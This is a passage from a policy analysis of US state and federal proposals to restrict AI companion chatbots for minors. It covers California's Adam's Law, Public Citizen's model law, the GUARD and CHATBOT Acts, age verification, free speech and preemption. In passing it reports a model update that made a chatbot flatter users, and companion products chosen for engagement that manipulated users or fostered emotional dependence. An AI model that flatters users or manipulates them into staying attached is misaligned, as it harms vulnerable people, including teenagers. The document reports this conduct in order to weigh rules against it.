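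Public Citizen has drafted its own bill for state legislators, and the text doesn't name Branch as its author. The *Model State Law* would bar companies from giving minors a chatbot with any "restricted human-like AI feature". A chatbot has such a feature if it claims to be human or to have sentience, emotions or desires; simulates a personal relationship, such as that of a friend, romantic partner or therapist; or nudges the user to come back for companionship or emotional support. Companies would need reasonable age verification, but could offer minors and unverified users a version without these features.

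This avoids much of Newsom's objection, because a teenager could still use a chatbot for homework. The permitted version might resemble the plainer chatbot that adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study rated about as helpful as the affectionate one.

The model law, however, has a weakness similar to AB 1064's. Companies would have to "ensure" that minors never get the restricted features, but a language model trained on human writing easily produces phrases like "I'd love to help", which, read literally, is a claim to have emotions. A court would probably ignore a stray phrase, though the draft has no exception for one, or for a story in which a character is sad.

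Enforcement would also be easier than under either California bill. A minor would not have to prove harm to sue over a chatbot that broke the rules, and could recover $100 to $750 per incident, or actual damages if higher. Families could bring class actions. The attorney general could seek up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if it was intentional.

Public Citizen also advises legislators to let companies phase out access for minors who already use these products, while blocking new underage users. It warns that sudden changes to chatbots have triggered mental health crises in people who depended on them. This is an important concession for anyone who supports a ban, because the children most attached to a companion may be hurt most by a sudden ban.

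### Adam's Law

In October 2025, supporters of AB 1064 tried to bypass the legislature by submitting a ballot initiative that drew heavily on the vetoed bill, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure. Other child safety groups objected to its content and to settling the matter outside the legislature. One of them, Children Now, wrote that it had "numerous loopholes". The two organizations halted the effort, and legislators used its framework as a starting point for new bills.

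Newsom signed one of these, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Its official name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, which quotes Raine's parents calling the law "a serious and much needed step forward". OpenAI, which the Raines are suing, also supported it.

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot but no longer lets companies ignore users' ages. Companies must either use an age signal from the user's device or app store or apply the main protections for minors to everyone. Parents set the signal when setting up a child's device, so a teenager who borrows a parent's tablet may still be identified as an adult.

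Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. By default, a minor's chatbot won't carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications. Sessions will stop after an hour, with a limit of two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. In the interview, Branch had suggested two hours as "a start of conversation".

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest in a minor, encouraging reliance on them for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. These restrictions are close to Public Citizen's list, but "reasonable measures" is a weaker standard than "ensure", and a chatbot may still present itself as a friend. A California teachers' union had asked legislators to prohibit simulated friendship too.

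For the 15-year-old, the biggest change would come if the company decided she was in credible and imminent danger. It would then have to either notify a parent whose account is linked to hers or help her connect directly to a crisis line. Lecher (2026) writes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that companies must alert parents, but the text of the law lets them choose the crisis line instead. Once the company knows that she has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

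Adam's Law also brings back the audits that legislators had dropped from SB 243. The first are due by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers the makers of most specialist companion apps, the products Branch worries about most.

Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap in timing. It deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors, including the break reminders. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacements do. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

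### Laws in other states

Public Citizen's tracker, last updated on 23 June 2026, listed 13 enacted laws in 11 states. More than half of the bills on it had failed. The tracker omits the Utah law that Branch mentioned. Two more California laws followed in September, for a total of at least 15.

The tracker classifies nine of the 13 laws, like SB 243, as protecting people from extreme harms. Only Washington's law is in the same category as AB 1064, while Georgia's covers some manipulative features. New York's legislature had also passed a bill that builds on AB 1064's language.

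Outright bans have succeeded only for narrower groups of products. A Minnesota bill to prevent minors from accessing chatbots, the only one the tracker describes this way, failed. New York has banned companion chatbots for minors on social media platforms. In September 2026, Newsom signed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization. New York's legislature also passed a moratorium on toys with companion chatbots, but a similar bill failed in Maryland.

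## A federal ban for minors and the alternatives to it

A state ban protects only the children in that state, and few legislatures have passed even a narrow one. In the essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Branch applauds the state laws but asks Congress for a comprehensive federal approach. The 1998 Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) gives strong protection only to children under 13. Two later bills, COPPA 2.0 and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), would have covered older teenagers. The Senate passed KOSA in 2024 by 91 to 3, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*, but members of both parties blocked it in the House. Branch thinks Congress could have adapted KOSA for AI but now needs a new approach.

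### Branch's ban and the fallbacks

Branch's first choice is for Congress to bar minors from some "emotionally immersive" companion chatbots, especially those that draw children into private, unsupervised chats. Branch compares this to age limits on tobacco, alcohol, gambling and pornography. The essay doesn't define "emotionally immersive" or explain how companies would check ages. Critics of a ban mostly object on these two points.

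In case a ban is politically impossible, Branch suggests five other measures. Under one, a federal agency would presume that a companion is high-risk if it targets adolescents or offers emotional support. Developers would need an independent audit before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards. The audit could catch problems before a child is hurt, but somebody has to decide what counts as a pass. An auditor can count dangerous replies in test conversations, while emotional dependence might take months to appear. Branch cites the European Union's AI Act as a similar law, although the Act lets most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves.

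Branch also proposes third-party certification, like the Underwriters Laboratories mark on electrical goods. Parents could look for the mark when choosing a product. Unlike a toaster, however, a chatbot can change after testing, because the company can change its model at any time. OpenAI did this with a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. A certificate would therefore have to lapse whenever the model changed significantly.

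New data protection standards would apply to all AI products, because the federal health privacy law doesn't cover what people tell a companion. Users and their parents could see, correct, delete and export the data, and companies couldn't use sensitive data for targeted advertising. This would make what teenagers tell a companion less profitable, but an app funded by subscriptions could operate much as before. Parental access could also endanger some teenagers, such as a gay 16-year-old with hostile parents.

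Congress is considering a bill along these lines, Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act. It would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and restrict training on minors' data. A Senate committee advanced the bill in August 2026 but removed its private right of action, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

Branch would model liability on the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which makes shipping companies pay for spills even if they weren't careless, generally up to a limit, and makes them show in advance that they can pay. If companion companies needed similar insurance, insurers would have a reason to demand safer products. Branch concedes that emotional harm is harder to track than oil, but this is a bigger problem than Branch suggests, because a family that didn't have to prove carelessness would still have to prove that the chatbot caused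 the harm. OpenAI disputes causation in the Raine case.

The last fallback is the crisis protocol, in which a trained person joins a dangerous conversation and the company notifies the parents. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 7,000 an hour. Branch wants a person to step in only if the danger continues, and most of these users are probably adults, but the companies would still need many trained staff. A false alarm would also bring a stranger into a teenager's private conversation.

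### The GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, is close to Branch's first choice. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves or others, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office.

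The original text would have required age checks for chatbots in general. After criticism, the sponsors narrowed it to AI companions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says the new definition focuses on systems that engage with a user's "emotional disclosures" or present a "persistent identity, persona or character". The revised bill also accepts more ways of verifying age, but raises the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation.

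The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the narrowed bill on 30 April 2026. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported the vote as 22 to 0. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Blake Moore introduced a House version the same day, according to *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), from Foushee's office. In September, *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, an advocacy page that supports the bill, still listed it as pending on the Senate floor. The full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it by early December 2026.

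The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, leaves the decision to parents. Companies would have to set up "family accounts" through which parents oversee their children's chatbot use and consent to a teenager's use, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The most protective settings would be on by default, and companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from materially assisting suicide. The committee advanced the bill on 5 August 2026. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, reports that parents could also set time limits and turn off notifications and reward features.

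A 15-year-old might tell a role-play character that she has thought about harming herself. Under the GUARD Act, the company couldn't offer her the character at all. Under the CHATBOT Act, she could use it if a parent agreed, but the company would have to refer her to crisis resources if she was suicidal and, if her account was linked to a family account, tell her parent.

Branch doesn't appear to have commented publicly on either bill. The GUARD Act closely resembles the ban in the essay, but the resemblance doesn't mean Branch endorses the bill. Public Citizen is not on the Commerce Committee's list of groups supporting the CHATBOT Act. It also did not sign Fairplay's *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025), in which eight child safety and consumer groups welcomed the original bill but asked its sponsors to focus more on features that maximize engagement.

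### Whether anything short of a ban would work

Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, where Branch once held a fellowship, thinks a ban is the minimum. In a reply to the essay, published in *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that the harms can't be patched because they come from the companies' incentives and the technology itself. A company can't foresee everything a chatbot will write, and if it also makes money from attachment, it has little reason to reduce it. Rotenberg calls the GUARD Act "the starting point, not the ceiling" for national policy.

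His argument is strongest for products that select replies for engagement, as Chai's did. It is weaker for companions in general, since one of them, Flourish, didn't manipulate users who were leaving. Flourish might still foster dependence in other ways.

Gaia Bernstein makes a similar case in terms of public health in *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), a policy brief for the Brookings Institution. Bernstein argues that a company that makes its companion less engaging will lose users to rivals that don't. A rule that applies to every company removes this disadvantage. Bernstein would require companion companies, like drug companies, to prove that a product is safe before they sell it. They would have to show that it stays within its guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Because many companions are already on the market, Bernstein considers recalls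 more urgent, and describes bills like the GUARD Act as recalls in effect.

This is an attractive way to justify a ban while the evidence is incomplete, because the companies would have to produce the evidence. But the ban isn't quite like a recall, after which a manufacturer can fix the product and sell it again. The GUARD Act bans companions for minors as a category, so a company could sell to minors again only by removing the features that made its product a companion, even if it had good evidence that the original was safe. Bernstein's approval process would need a separate law, and showing that a chatbot doesn't displace friendships might take years.

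### Separating companionship from general assistance

A ban on companion chatbots is much easier to defend if teenagers can still use a chatbot for calculus. Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center doubt that current products allow the two uses to be separated. In their reply to Branch, they point out that the same chatbot can help a teenager with calculus, then act as a friend and then as a therapist, without anyone announcing the change. They compare this to a savings account that quietly turns into a margin-trading account.

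Zittrain and Joseph would have minors choose a chatbot's role at the start of a conversation and keep that role locked until the end. A tutor would have to correct mistakes and let the student struggle a little, and a companion would have to be honest about its limitations. A licensed human might need to oversee a therapeutic role. Zittrain and Joseph warn that blocking chatbots entirely would deprive teenagers of useful technology, but they would allow the companion role to be disabled below a certain age. This brings their proposal closer to Branch's, and it could be a way to carry out a ban.

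But this approach depends on the model staying in its role. If safeguards weaken in long conversations, the model's adherence to its role might too. It is also unclear what an AI tutor should do when a student who is stuck on an essay says that her boyfriend has left her. A brief, kind reply seems harmless and a refusal seems cruel, but many such replies could lead to a relationship.

The GUARD Act's sponsors face the same difficulty. If the definition excludes ChatGPT, the ban misses the product involved in most of the deaths on Public Citizen's list. If it includes ChatGPT because the chatbot responds to emotional disclosures, minors could lose a general assistant unless OpenAI built them a version without those responses. EFF worries that even a customer service chatbot could fall within the definition if it sympathizes with a frustrated customer.

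Public Citizen's model state law deals with this better by restricting particular features and letting companies offer minors a version without them. Branch's essay asks for a ban on "certain" companions, wording that leaves room for this approach but doesn't specify which companions the ban would cover.

### Checking ages without exposing everyone

To keep minors out, a company has to find out who is an adult. EFF objects that the methods in the revised GUARD Act, such as financial records or a verified app store account, are tied to a person's real identity. Millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank. Others may not want to link their name to a service where they discuss their health or their marriage. EFF expects small developers to block younger users entirely or remove conversational features rather than risk fines of $250,000 for a mistake.

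The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, prefers a "child flag". Under the proposal in ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), parents would mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and apps would have to check for the mark. Adults would not have to prove their age. This is the least intrusive option, but it is voluntary for parents, so it would do least for children whose parents aren't paying attention. A teenager could also borrow another device.

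Software that estimates age from a selfie is a possible compromise. ITIF cites a rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, which sells the service. That number appears to match one Yoti has published for recognizing that teenagers are under 25, not under 18. A chatbot company that used 25 as its threshold would have to ask many adults in their early twenties for further proof, while a threshold of 18 would let more 17-year-olds in.

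Branch doesn't discuss any of these drawbacks in the essay. Character.AI's restriction on minors, which Branch welcomed, provides little evidence of how much privacy adults would give up.

### Teenagers who would lose help

ITIF also argues that a ban would cut some teenagers off from support. Much of rural America is short of mental health professionals, and a chatbot is available at night and costs little or nothing. Some teenagers want to ask about their sexuality or an illness without telling anyone they know. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* adds that the bill has no exception for parental consent and treats a 13-year-old the same as a 16-year-old. EFF gives the example of a deployed military parent who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. The GUARD Act seems to forbid this if the storyteller is a persistent character, and that prohibition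 is hard to justify.

ITIF also rejects the comparison with alcohol and tobacco, arguing that every cigarette is harmful while chatbots differ from one another. It would rely on parental controls, such as time limits and content filters, and on narrower rules about crisis referrals and chatbots that offer professional services.

Branch responds that a constantly attentive companion can become "a powerful emotional crutch" for a lonely teenager and may make it harder to learn social skills. Bernstein cites early research suggesting that young people with weak social skills are the most likely to retreat to chatbots. Bernstein also writes that children routinely get around parental controls and that companies have little incentive to enforce them. The parents most likely to use these controls are probably those who already know what their child is doing.

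A ban could help some teenagers and hurt others. The finding that Replika halted suicidal thoughts in 3% of users relies on students' own reports, and nobody has run a trial to show how many minors a ban would help or hurt. The harm would be smaller if teenagers could still use a general assistant that answered health questions and referred them to a person when necessary, and larger if companies responded to heavy penalties by shutting minors out of general assistants too.

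### Whether the First Amendment permits a ban

Minors have free speech rights, and so do the adults who would have to verify their age. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains how courts might treat another child safety bill, and much of its analysis applies to the GUARD Act. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must then show a compelling reason and use the narrowest means, and few laws survive this test. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law must serve an important interest without burdening "substantially more speech than necessary". Some courts have found that limits on design features don't restrict speech at all, and such limits are much easier to defend.

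The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny when it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography websites. The ruling gives some support to Branch's comparison with pornography, but the Texas law covers material that is legally obscene for minors, and a chatbot telling a user it missed them is not obscene. Where the material isn't obscene for minors, some courts have applied strict scrutiny to limits on minors' access to online platforms and struck them down. Branch's comparisons with alcohol and tobacco help even less, because selling those products isn't speech.

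ITIF thinks the GUARD Act is unlikely to survive in court because it restricts a wide range of speech and its restrictions depend on the speech's content. The sponsors' best reply may be that a companion chatbot is a product. The Florida judge in Garcia's case declined, at an early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. If higher courts took the same view, much of ITIF's objection would disappear, although age checks could still burden users' right to receive information.

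A ban on memory or unprompted notifications probably has a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge than a ban on simulated friendship, because simulated friendship consists largely of what the chatbot says. The Center for Democracy and Technology told senators that the CHATBOT Act also raises "significant constitutional concerns", according to the education news outlet K-12 Dive. In the essay, Branch mentions the First Amendment objection to KOSA but doesn't answer it.

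### Federal protection without preemption

Branch wants a federal law but opposes federal preemption of state laws. These positions are compatible because Congress can set a minimum and let states go further. In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, Branch called a 2026 draft bill "a disastrous proposal." The bill would bar states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, and Branch complained that it failed to address AI companions or harm to young people's mental health. Branch worries that Congress would remove existing protections in return for federal ones it may never pass, which is reasonable given what happened to KOSA. The draft might still spare many chatbot laws, since a limit on how long a minor can chat doesn't obviously regulate model development.

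Companies have a real complaint about the alternative, a patchwork of state rules. ITIF counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills as of August 2026, and it objects that the amended GUARD Act would leave this patchwork in place. That also means the act would not threaten stricter state laws.

The KIDS Act, a package the House passed on 29 June 2026, is the most advanced test of the question. The March version of its chatbot rules required chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to advise a break after three hours, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). These rules resemble SB 243 and are much weaker than Adam's Law. In May, 44 attorneys general warned that the package would broadly preempt state laws, including those on chatbots, according to the California Attorney General's *Don't Call It Kids' Safety if Kids Aren't Safe* (2026).

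House negotiators then changed the text. The Congressional Research Service reads the version that passed as a "federal floor" that would displace only conflicting state laws and expressly preserves product liability law and stronger state protections for minors. California could presumably keep the one-hour session limit in Adam's Law, since a company can obey both that limit and the federal law. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell nevertheless said the language would have prevented landmark social media cases in California, while Representative Frank Pallone said its purpose was to let states pass stronger laws. The text seems to support Pallone's reading, but courts would decide what counts as a conflict.

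The White House has also said it would spare child safety laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) read it as telling federal agencies to leave state laws on online child safety alone. Fairplay doubted in *AI Executive Order Still Puts Children at Risk* (2025) that the exemption would hold in practice. Before the order, Branch objected in a Public Citizen statement that the Senate had already rejected preemption 99 to 1 and that lobbyists were going to the White House to get around the vote.

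A separate package may pose the greater risk to state laws. Children and Screens' *Policy Update July 2026* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn has been negotiating with the White House to combine her version of KOSA with preemption of state AI laws. The package might contain an exemption, since MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes that the administration has asked Congress not to preempt state rules that protect children from harmful chatbots. Depending on its wording, an exemption for child safety might save only part of laws like SB 243, which protect adults as well as children.
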